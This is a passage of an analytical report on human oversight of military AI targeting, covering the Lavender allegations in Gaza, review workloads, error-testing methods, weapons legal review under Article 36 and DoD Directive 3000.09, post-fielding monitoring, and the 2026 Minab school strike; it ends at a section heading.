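The best-known claims about human review in a real war concern Lavender, software that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published these claims in April 2024. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the outlets had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers.

In the account that Nadibaidze and colleagues summarise, Lavender scored each of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. For the first two weeks of the war, personnel checked samples of the resulting list. They stopped when a sample showed 90 per cent accuracy, and from then on the military treated the list as an order. According to a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one officer usually spent about "20 seconds" on each name, enough to confirm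 that the target was male. The list held 37,000 people at its peak, according to a source quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Another source in the article said they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israel Defence Forces (IDF) denied this. Their statement to the Guardian, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives they may attack. It adds that the IDF use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts who is one. A longer account from the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, says an entry in Lavender can never be the sole basis for a target. Under the rules it describes, an analyst must examine the intelligence,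 an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

The accounts may conflict partly because the military describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Analysts could have skipped an independent examination that the rules required. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a fighter.

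Outsiders have not been able to settle the matter. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully verify the reported claims unless the military gives full access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of a review lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a later Washington Post investigation and think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. That investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, quotes an intelligence official as saying an officer must sign off on every recommendation. A signature does not show how long the officer looked, so records of review times and of how many names reviewers rejected would be much better evidence.

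Even if accurate, the 90 per cent figure would mean that 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 were there by mistake. But the figure came from a sample taken early in the war, and a list that grows because the force accepts lower scores will contain a larger share of mistakes. The reviewers may also have checked the names against intelligence files that were themselves wrong. An operator who checks only that the target is male can catch a mistake only when the target is a woman.

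If the account is right, automation bias was not the main problem. According to Longreads' extract, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists without requiring thorough checks. Sources in Arab News' report described constant pressure to produce more targets. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish automation bias from procedures that direct staff to trust an algorithm beyond its accuracy, which they treat as a failure by senior commanders. Training analysts to be sceptical will not help much if their superiors want names approved in seconds.

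### How much time review takes

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, about the number of targets struck on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran.

| Time for each recommendation | Work per day | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | One person for part of a day |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | Two posts, staffed round the clock |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | Seven posts, staffed round the clock |

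Staffing seven posts around the clock takes 21 eight-hour shifts a day, or about 30 people working five days a week, not counting cover for leave or illness. A commander who assigns one reviewer to 1,000 recommendations therefore limits how carefully that reviewer can check each one, whatever the written procedure requires.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors and also reject 10 per cent of the 900 correct recommendations, they approve 860 in all, of which 50, or about 6 per cent, are wrong. To reduce that share to 1 per cent while rejecting the same number of correct recommendations, they would have to catch 92 of the 100 errors.

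More time raises the catch rate only if analysts can check sources the software did not use, such as a recent image or a colleague who knows the area. An analyst who has only an old photograph of a building can study it for ten minutes without learning that the building has since become a school.

A force can also divide the same review hours unevenly. If 800 recommendations concern isolated military vehicles and take one minute each, the seven posts can give the other 200 about 46 minutes each. This works only if someone knows which recommendations are doubtful, and overconfident software doesn't identify them reliably. Alternatively, a force can limit the number of recommendations it acts on. One post that spends ten minutes on each can handle 144 a day, so a headquarters with two posts should act on no more than 288. Some real targets will escape as a result, and a launcher may drive away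 during the ten minutes. Commanders can accept a shorter review for urgent threats, but they should know how it affects the catch rate.

### Planting known errors

Testers can measure that rate by mixing recommendations they know to be wrong into a stream of correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones operators reject. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Kahn and colleagues' experiment offers a model for scoring, with four outcomes based on whether the advice is good or bad and whether the operator accepts or rejects it. Testers need all four because an operator who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

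The planted errors should resemble those the software makes, such as a timber lorry marked as a launcher, an outdated record or an undercount of civilians. Testers should also include images in which the software has missed a launcher, to measure errors of omission. Operators should work a full shift at the pace of real operations, with the usual radio calls and interruptions, and should not know which cases are planted. Planted errors should be infrequent, because if every third recommendation is a fake, operators will soon look harder than they would in service. The test system must not be connected to a weapon.

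If operators catch 25 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is plausibly between 36 and 64 per cent. If they catch 200 of 400, the range narrows to about 45 to 55 per cent. At a realistic error rate of 10 per cent, planting 400 errors takes 4,000 recommendations, or four days at 1,000 a day. Testers should spread the errors across at least 20 operators, because 400 answers from one tired person would mostly reflect how that person works.

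The catch rate alone does not show whether review is worthwhile. For that, testers compare the software alone, the operators alone and the two together on the same material. Here are invented results for 100 launchers and 900 other vehicles:

| | Other vehicles wrongly approved | Launchers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 18 | 90 |
| Operators alone | 27 | 70 |
| Operators reviewing the software's flags | 9 | 85 |

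Operators and software together wrongly approve fewer vehicles than either does alone, but they miss five launchers that the software had found. The operators let through nine of the software's 18 errors. Working alone, they approved only 3 per cent of the vehicles that were not launchers, so if their mistakes were independent of the software's, they would have let through about one of the 18 at most.

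Automation bias may explain only part of the difference, since a tarpaulin that fools the software may also fool the operators. Testers can check by showing those 18 vehicles to operators who never see the software's flags. If these operators approve five of them, the pictures are hard to interpret, and the flags account for about four of the nine mistakes. Better images would help with the five, and a better interface or training would help with the other four.

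The same test can compare ways to reduce overtrust. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only when they ask, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But participants in their own studies had committed to an answer before the robot responded, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. A force should therefore try each measure on its own operators before relying on it.

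If operators and software together approve as many wrong targets as the software does alone, the operators' review adds delay without protecting anyone. The military then has to give operators more time or better information, or restrict the system as it would if nobody were checking it.

Errors are harder to plant when the software judges people rather than vehicles, because testers seldom know for certain who is a fighter. Testers can write fictional files instead. One might describe a plumber whose phone is often near those of known fighters and include, two screens further in, a work record that explains why. The test then measures whether reviewers open the record in the time they have. Reviewers who have 20 seconds and check only the target's sex would approve the plumber.

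## Legal review and the decision to field a system

Before a force may use a system, a lawyer has to judge whether the force could use it lawfully, and senior officials then have to accept the remaining risk or refuse it. Test results do not replace either step, even when they show how many mistakes the system's operators catch.

### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties, though few have published a standing procedure. The United States is not a party but has required reviews under its own policy since 1974. The duty applies to states that buy weapons as well as those that make them, so a state that imports a munition cannot rely on the seller's review. The treaty lets each state choose its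 review method and does not require it to publish the result.

For an ordinary weapon, the lawyer asks whether a treaty bans it, whether it would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can direct it at a particular military objective and limit its effects, and whether it would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. A rifle passes this review easily. The soldier who fires it decides whom to shoot, and separate rules on attacks govern that decision.

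With an autonomous weapon, the lawyer also has to ask whether a commander can follow those rules when software selects the target. The munition that seeks out rocket launchers carries an ordinary explosive charge, so most of the standard questions are easy to answer. Its lawfulness depends mainly on what testers found about its software.

| What the lawyer has to decide | Evidence from testers | A result that should cause concern |
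|---|---|---|
| Can the munition tell launchers from other vehicles? | False-positive rate for each kind of vehicle in each permitted terrain, with the margin of uncertainty | A low average, but 5% for timber lorries |
| Can an attack stop if civilians appear? | Trials in which people approach the target late in the attack | The munition never breaks off |
| Will the effects stay near the target? | Accuracy of hits and spread of fragments | Fragments reach houses outside the permitted area |
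| Do the limits work? | Failure rates of the timer, boundary and recall signal, including under jamming | Recall works only with a clear signal |
| Who suffers from the errors? | Each kind of error for each group and setting | The software misses 70% of wheelchair users |

The law sets no threshold for these figures, so a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent is neither lawful nor unlawful in itself. The lawyer can, however, compare it with the record of weapons already in service or of soldiers doing the same job. The most useful outcome is often a conditional finding, such as "lawful against two named launcher models, on open farmland, for up to 90 minutes". The commander who launches the munition must receive those conditions, and must still apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to each attack, because a lawful weapon can be used unlawfully.

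### How bias can make an attack unlawful

SIPRI's 2025 report links bias to breaches of all three rules on attacks, but in each case the breach depends on how people use the system. A biased system is therefore not automatically an unlawful weapon, and what the commander knew or should have found out matters a great deal.

The rule of distinction in Additional Protocol I requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The audited software that wrongly flags 3 per cent of civilian men aged 15 to 50 and 0.2 per cent of civilian women as fighters would wrongly flag 150 men and 10 women in a town with 5,000 of each. If the town also has 50 fighters, all men of that age, and the software finds 45 of them, only 45 of the 195 men it flags are fighters. A flag that is wrong more than three times in four leaves plenty of doubt, so an attack based on the flag alone would break the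 rule. A force that has seen these figures and keeps attacking on such flags would struggle to defend the civilian deaths as honest mistakes.

Proportionality depends on the civilian harm a commander expects. If the software that misses most wheelchair users counts 23 people near a clinic, the true number could be anywhere from about 24, if everyone is on foot, to about 230, if everyone uses a wheelchair. The commander can't use the error rates to correct the count without knowing who is there. But the error rates do show that the count is unusable near a clinic, and a commander who relied on it anyway could not claim to have reasonably expected at most 23 casualties.

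The rule on precautions removes most of the benefit a force might gain from never measuring bias. A commander who knew nothing of the flaw might reasonably have trusted the count, but planners must take every feasible precaution. Any force that can test its software at all can compare errors between groups, so a force that skipped the comparison would struggle to show that it had met the rule. Once planners know the results, they can take specific precautions, such as telephoning the clinic, sending a second drone, or waiting.

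### When an update needs a new review

A state that changes a weapon enough has in effect acquired a new one. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires a legal review when a service modifies a weapon. It also requires new approval from senior officials if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those they approved, but it sets no threshold for what counts as substantial.

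Some changes are easy to judge. A larger typeface on the operator's screen doesn't affect the software's job, targets or surroundings, while retraining the software for snow changes the surroundings and adding a third launcher model changes the targets. Retraining on the same data is harder to judge, because the software may make different mistakes even though its job stays the same. The sensible course is to run the stored tests again and send the new version back to the reviewers if its errors have changed.

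Small updates can also add up to a large change. If a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent rises by a tenth with each of ten updates, it ends at about 0.26 per cent, though no single update looked substantial. The directive compares a modified weapon with the version that officials approved, not with the version before it. That is the right baseline, but someone has to keep the approved version and its results for comparison. Lawyers can make this easier by writing limits into the approval, such as a requirement that they review the weapon again if a new version's false-positive rate is above 0.1 per cent.

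### Software that only advises

Weapons lawyers may never review decision-support software. The software does not fire anything, so a ministry can reasonably conclude that it is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare. Whether it is part of a "method" of warfare is debatable.

Oddly, the American directive could cover a recognition program installed in a munition but not the same program installed on a headquarters server that sends targets to 50 crews. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that uses autonomy to identify targets, cue them to operators or prioritize them. Just Security makes a related point about networks of connected systems, where most of the autonomy may lie outside the individual weapon.

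Legal review of all advisory software would be unworkable, because commanders also use weather forecasts, maps and spreadsheets to plan attacks, and there are few weapons lawyers. A person still decides on each attack and must follow the rules on attacks, whatever the software recommended.

But those rules protect civilians only if the person can tell when the software is wrong. An analyst with 20 seconds for each name cannot discover that a program treats migrant workers as fighters, but a reviewer with the audit results can. States should therefore review software that a commander would rely on to judge whether a target is lawful, estimate how many civilians an attack will harm, or choose a weapon. This test would cover Lavender and Maven, but usually not a weather forecast.

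### Directive 3000.09 as a procedure

For the weapons it covers, the directive adds two reviews by senior officials to the usual tests and legal checks. The first comes before formal development, which starts when a design is mature enough for the Pentagon to commit to building it. The second comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. Sending a prototype to a unit in combat counts as fielding, but using one in an exercise does not.

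Programme officials must first establish whether the weapon needs senior review. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber tools, unarmed platforms or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It exempts four other kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, provided that nobody intends them to have an autonomous mode;
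- weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against fast or massed attacks;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

The two defensive exemptions apply only if an operator supervises the weapon and its targets are equipment. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt, but they don't need anyone outside the programme to confirm the exemption. A working group of policy, legal, testing and military staff gives advice on request.

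All other autonomous weapons need the approval of three officials before development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Any one of the three can stop a weapon at either review.

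| Subject | Before development, officials verify that | Before fielding, officials verify that |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | The service has demonstrated it, including through training and doctrine |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish its attacks within set limits, or else stop or ask | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
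| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone will monitor for changes in conditions |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can correct faults quickly |
| The 2020 AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

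The two "no separate item" entries are a weakness. Before development, officials can examine only how the design is meant to limit the risk to timber lorries. By the fielding review, testers have measured that risk, but the list doesn't require the three officials to compare the result with the original aim. The general testing requirements partly cover this, and a careful official would ask anyway. A better list would require the measured error rates for non-targets alongside the limits set at the start.

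The development review also matters less when a company designs a weapon with its own money. If the Pentagon buys the finished product, the weapon would seem to face only the fielding review, and by then changing the design is slow and expensive.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to announce it. The waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain.

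### A ship's gun and a munition that hunts launchers

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships and bases from incoming missiles. Kathleen Hicks, who signed the 2023 directive as Deputy Secretary, cited Phalanx as an example of the autonomy that American forces have used for decades (DefenseScoop, 2023). On a crewed ship, Phalanx needs no senior review because it fires at equipment, an operator can stop it, and an attack leaves only seconds to respond. The navy must still test it, train its crew and have lawyers review it.

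The Patriot, which killed three allied airmen in 2003, seems to fit the same exemption when it defends a base under an operator's supervision. The text does not exclude crewed aircraft from "equipment". The need to fire within seconds is a good reason not to require approval for each shot, but a poor one for skipping a review held years earlier. Long experience with such weapons is a better reason to skip the review, though it applies less to a new design with newly trained software.

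The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is harder to justify because it does not require the attack to be fast or massed, and a mistaken shot could kill a fishing crew to protect a vessel with no one aboard.

The munition that hunts launchers needs both reviews because it fits none of the exemptions. It searches for targets instead of defending something, and no operator selects the particular launcher it attacks. Its makers could not call it semi-autonomous by arguing that the commander selected "all launchers of this model", because under the directive a type of target is not a specific target group.

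Before development, the munition's makers would have to show that the timer and boundary will work as the commander intends, how the design limits the danger to lorries, and how they plan to test these things. Before fielding, they would have to produce the test results, the training programme, the completed legal review and a monitoring plan. If the army later wanted to use the munition in snow, and that use differed substantially from what was originally approved, the munition would need both reviews again.

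The makers could avoid senior review by adding a step in which an operator selects each truck. The munition would then count as semi-autonomous, even if its software could still attack alone. The exemption depends on the intended use, and as Anduril's Altius drones showed, policy may be the only thing keeping such a weapon under human approval. The directive forbids commanders to switch to autonomous use without specific approval, but a force facing jamming would be tempted to do so anyway. Officials should therefore ask what the weapon can do as well as how the service intends to use it.

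According to Just Security, there were no reports by July 2026 that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so. Projects under development, such as armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually produce one.

### British and NATO practice

The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I, and military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out its weapons reviews. A separate ministry policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers military AI in general, not just weapons. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Decision-support software is therefore less likely to go without any scrutiny than it is under the American directive, though an ethical assessment is not a legal review.

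NATO leaves weapons reviews to its members. Two of them, the United States and Turkey, are not parties to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires such reviews. In 2022 the alliance set up a Data and AI Review Board to help members apply its principles and to develop a certification standard, but the board cannot stop a member from fielding a weapon. NATO also buys software for itself, including a version of Maven in 2025. Article 36 binds states, not the alliance, so members that use the shared software must decide among themselves who reviews it.

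### What is in force in December 2026

The 2023 directive is the latest known public version. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update by 3 September to ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The Pentagon may have made an unpublished revision, though a 2023 law requires it to notify Congress of changes to the directive.

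The memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz. The memorandum still requires agencies to test AI systems for security and reliability, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The five AI principles of 2020 have weaker standing than the directive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 redefined "responsible AI" without formally withdrawing the principles. It rejected "utopian idealism", opposed ideologically tuned models, and called for models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military use. It treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. It also counted testing and certification among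 the possible obstacles to rapid fielding.

A weapon that goes through senior review must still meet the 2020 principles on paper, because the directive makes them a condition of both reviews. Other military AI has no such requirement. The meaning of "bias" has also shifted. The presidential memorandum forbids AI that would "embed ideological bias", which might lead a tester to check whether a chatbot favours one political party. The 2020 principle on unintended bias also covers software that overlooks people in wheelchairs. A force that dropped that principle would lose its clearest policy reason to look for this fault, though IHL would still give it a legal reason.

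Changes in staff and budgets may matter more than changes in wording. Under the directive, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for tests under realistic conditions, approves test plans for major programmes and directs what further testing a weapon needs after its software changes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. With half the staff, it can examine fewer weapons or examine each one less closely. The 2027 budget request would also cut its funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

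The Pentagon's chief AI office has also lost some independence. It used to report to the Deputy Secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, as the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains. The stated purpose was to drive AI adoption. Andrew Mapes of the AI office told Federal News Network, in *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), that the change sent "strong signals" that AI was a priority. The AI office writes the guidance on testing AI in weapons, and the Under Secretary is one of the three people who approve weapons for development. The Under Secretary therefore has to promote AI, oversee the guidance on testing it and judge whether a weapon's test plans are good enough.

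An audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, found that nearly half of the Pentagon's plan for implementing responsible AI was unfinished (Bureaucracy Times, *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets*, 2026). The article also reports that the AI oversight office was 70 per cent understaffed and that the main coordinating council had gone months without meeting. The directive requires weapons to follow this plan, so reviewers may be checking them against unfinished standards.

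Congress had not put the review process into law by 5 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, completed in June, would do so. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require records of how systems select targets and a central store of data on failures and near misses. It would make the testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work against enemies who adapt, though the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget the same year. A statute's large advantage over the directive is that a defence secretary could not rewrite it.

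### Too slow, or too secret?

Some American officials see the senior reviews as an obstacle. Lawfare reported that leaders in the department had read the original 2012 directive as a de facto barrier to autonomous systems. Misunderstanding of the policy was part of the problem. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a human to authorise each engagement, but CSIS pointed out that it did not. A supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a base may not need senior review. According to Breaking Defense, the 2012 version also left people unsure how to start a review, which the 2023 revision tried to fix by setting out the procedure.

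Pressure for speed has grown since. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", quoted in Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026). A later memo is meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, with initial operations by October 2027, to build uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply. Officials want it to have powers like those of a military service, including over acquisition, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The 2023 directive requires the services and the special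 operations command to submit weapons for review, but it gives other combatant commands duties mainly as users. An update should make clear that the new command must submit the weapons it buys.

Delay is a problem when software changes quickly. A two-month review would add about 6 per cent to a three-year development programme, but a drone maker that updates its software every two weeks would produce four new versions while it waited. Reviewers can reduce the delay by approving a range of changes in advance, such as any update that stays within the tested terrain and error limits. Cutting testing staff lengthens the delay, because the three officials cannot responsibly decide until someone has produced the evidence.

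Other critics consider the process too permissive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Its main standards are words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", and everyone who applies them works for the department that wants the weapon. Requiring three officials to agree provides some protection, since they have different jobs and any one can refuse, but the protection is weaker when all three answer to a secretary who has made speed the priority.

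Outsiders cannot tell how the officials use this discretion. DefenseScoop asked in 2023 whether the Pentagon had assessed any autonomous weapon under the directive and got no clear answer. A law passed in 2024 requires annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which helps legislators more than the public.

The complaint about secrecy and discretion is stronger than the complaint about delay, partly because outsiders cannot show that reviews are slow without knowing how many weapons officials have reviewed or how long the reviews took. The Pentagon has good reason to hide a weapon's error rates, which an enemy could exploit, but much less reason to hide the yearly number of reviews, refusals and waivers, or how long a review typically takes.

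## Monitoring a system after it is fielded

The evidence officials use to approve a system soon goes out of date. Testers may have shown that a munition recognises two models of launcher on farmland. A year later, the enemy may have disguised its launchers as timber lorries, refugees may have moved into the farms, and engineers may have installed several new versions of the software. Even when the software stays the same, records go out of date, for example when a barracks becomes a school. A force therefore has to keep measuring errors after fielding a system, and decide in advance how many would make it stop using it.

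### Logging, checking and suspending

Monitoring starts with a log of every recommendation, including those that people rejected. For each one, the log should contain:

- the images and records the software used, the date of each, and the software version;
- what the software recommended, its confidence score and any warning it displayed;
- who approved or rejected the recommendation, how long they had it open, what else they consulted, and whether they dismissed a warning.

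The force then compares its strikes with later evidence, such as new satellite images, hospital records and accounts from residents. The reviewers should not be the people who chose the targets. They should check a random sample of strikes as well as those that draw complaints, because many mistakes produce no complaint.

Suppose the force accepts one wrong target in every 100 strikes and checks 200 strikes. A system with exactly that error rate will make two errors on average, and sometimes three or four, so a rule of suspending at the third error would often suspend a system that meets the limit. If the force waits until the sixth error, it will wrongly suspend that system less than 2 per cent of the time, and it will still catch a system with a true error rate of 5 per cent about 94 per cent of the time.

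Some mistakes should lead to suspension after a single case. If a strike hits a school, the same fault may soon cause a strike on a clinic. The suspension can be narrow, for instance covering only buildings whose records are more than a year old, so that the force can keep its missile defences running. Someone also has to confirm that the suspension is working. Commanders put the Patriot batteries on standby after the Tornado's loss in 2003, but one still shot down an F/A-18 ten days later.

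Investigators can use the log to replay the event by giving the same version of the software the same inputs and checking whether it makes the same recommendation. Then they correct one input, such as an outdated building record, and run the software again. If the recommendation disappears, the record caused the error, but if it remains, the software itself is faulty. After the repair, testers repeat the relevant tests, and an official outside the unit decides whether to lift the suspension.

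### Deaths that nobody records

Field error rates usually look lower than they are, because a force rarely learns of every mistake:

**recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors the force discovers**

If 5 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target and the force discovers one in five of these errors, it will record an error rate of 1 per cent. The true rate is five times the 1 per cent limit, but the chance of recording six or more errors in 200 strikes is still below 2 per cent.

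The places bombed most heavily are also the hardest to get information from. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the 2026 war and kept most foreign journalists out. Residents therefore had few ways to report who had died. A force that treats a lack of reports as a sign of success will count many of the strikes in such places as correct.

A better method is to divide errors by the number of strikes that someone checked, and to report the unresolved ones separately. If investigators examine 200 random strikes and find 150 correct, 10 wrong and 40 that they cannot settle, the error rate is between 5 and 25 per cent. That range is wide, but reporting it is less misleading than reporting 5 per cent, and it shows that the force needs better evidence.

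The American record in Iran illustrates the problem. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that his staff had spent a weekend examining 39 incidents described in a newspaper article. According to testimony reproduced by Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, Cooper said that only the school strike in Minab matched an American strike, and that the other 38 incidents did not involve American munitions. Some of those may well have been Israeli strikes. But a weekend is a short time to investigate 39 incidents, and the list included only those that reporters had heard about. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit 13,000 targets in its first month. The one match Cooper acknowledged is not enough to calculate an error rate for so many strikes.

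### What is established about Minab

On the morning of Saturday, 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, where Saturday is a school day. Teachers had heard that Tehran was being bombed and were phoning parents to come and collect their children. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian officials first put the death toll at 168, and a local prosecutor later reduced it to 156.

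The building once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a barrier separating it from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. Just Security lists other visible changes: three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils (Reuters, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*).

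The physical evidence suggests that the United States carried out the strike. Munitions experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and no other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. Cooper's testimony that the strike "correlated" with an American one is the closest thing to an official admission, but Cooper did not accept responsibility and called the site an active base of the Revolutionary Guards. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us."

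### What officials have told reporters

The explanation of how the school became a target comes almost entirely from anonymous sources. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that, according to a preliminary inquiry, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, reported much the same that day.

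Later accounts suggest that the military had the right information somewhere. An American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who develop targets did not know. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, dates the analyst's note to 2019 and blames intelligence systems that did not exchange data. The two accounts agree closely, though they may share a source.

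Three sources made a more serious allegation to CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the targeting platform itself contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". This is compatible with the claim that target developers did not know about the school, because an alert that a record is old gives staff a reason to check it but does not show what they will find.

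Reports about AI's role conflict more sharply. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Despite its headline, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (September 2026) lists reliance on Palantir's software in its summary as only one contributing factor, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

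### What the companies and the Pentagon have said

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That could be true even if Maven recommended the school as a target, since the program may have worked as its engineers intended but processed a wrong record.

Anthropic's language model Claude reportedly ran inside Maven at the time. Anthropic is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets, and that a human made the final decisions. The New York Times reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. The Decoder, by contrast, reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets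 on the first day. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic cannot monitor its own model in military use, and only the armed forces can.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike. In March it appointed a general from outside Central Command to lead the administrative inquiry, which can take sworn statements and lead to disciplinary action. Much of the work was complete by 1 July, according to the Associated Press, and members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth had told staff to expect no publication before the November elections (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). By contrast, after an American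 drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

### Where a check could have caught the mistake

If the press accounts are right, the military had several chances to notice that the building was a school:

| Step | Check that could have worked | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the record | Attach the analyst's note to the target's file | The note did not reach the people developing targets |
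| Keeping the no-strike list | Add the school to the list of protected sites | The list was out of date, and staff cuts stopped work on updating it |
| Developing the target | Compare old satellite images with new ones | It is unclear whether anyone asked for this |
| Responding to the software | Re-verify a record after an alert | Staff ignored repeated alerts |
| Approving the strike | Ask for the date of the latest image | Unknown |
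| Responding after the strike | Suspend attacks on other sites with records as old | Unknown |

Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, gave the account of the no-strike list to the Associated Press under his own name. Hegseth had sharply cut the size of that office.

Comparing images was probably the most practical check. The building was fixed, and the changes had been visible from above for years. The need for speed is a poor excuse for missing them, because planners can examine fixed targets before a war begins. If 200 of the 1,000 targets for the first day had old records, and each comparison took half an hour, 13 analysts could have done the work in a day. The real workload may have been much larger. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials added hundreds of sites to potential target lists in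 the weeks before the attack, though it is unclear whether the school was among them.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt users to verify it, and argues that a failure to configure them properly would have been preventable. But if CNN's sources are right, the alerts appeared and people overrode them. A force that expects users to override alerts should make the software withhold the target until someone confirms a recent image. Commanders could still make exceptions in an emergency, as long as the log recorded their name and reason.

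### AI or the target database?

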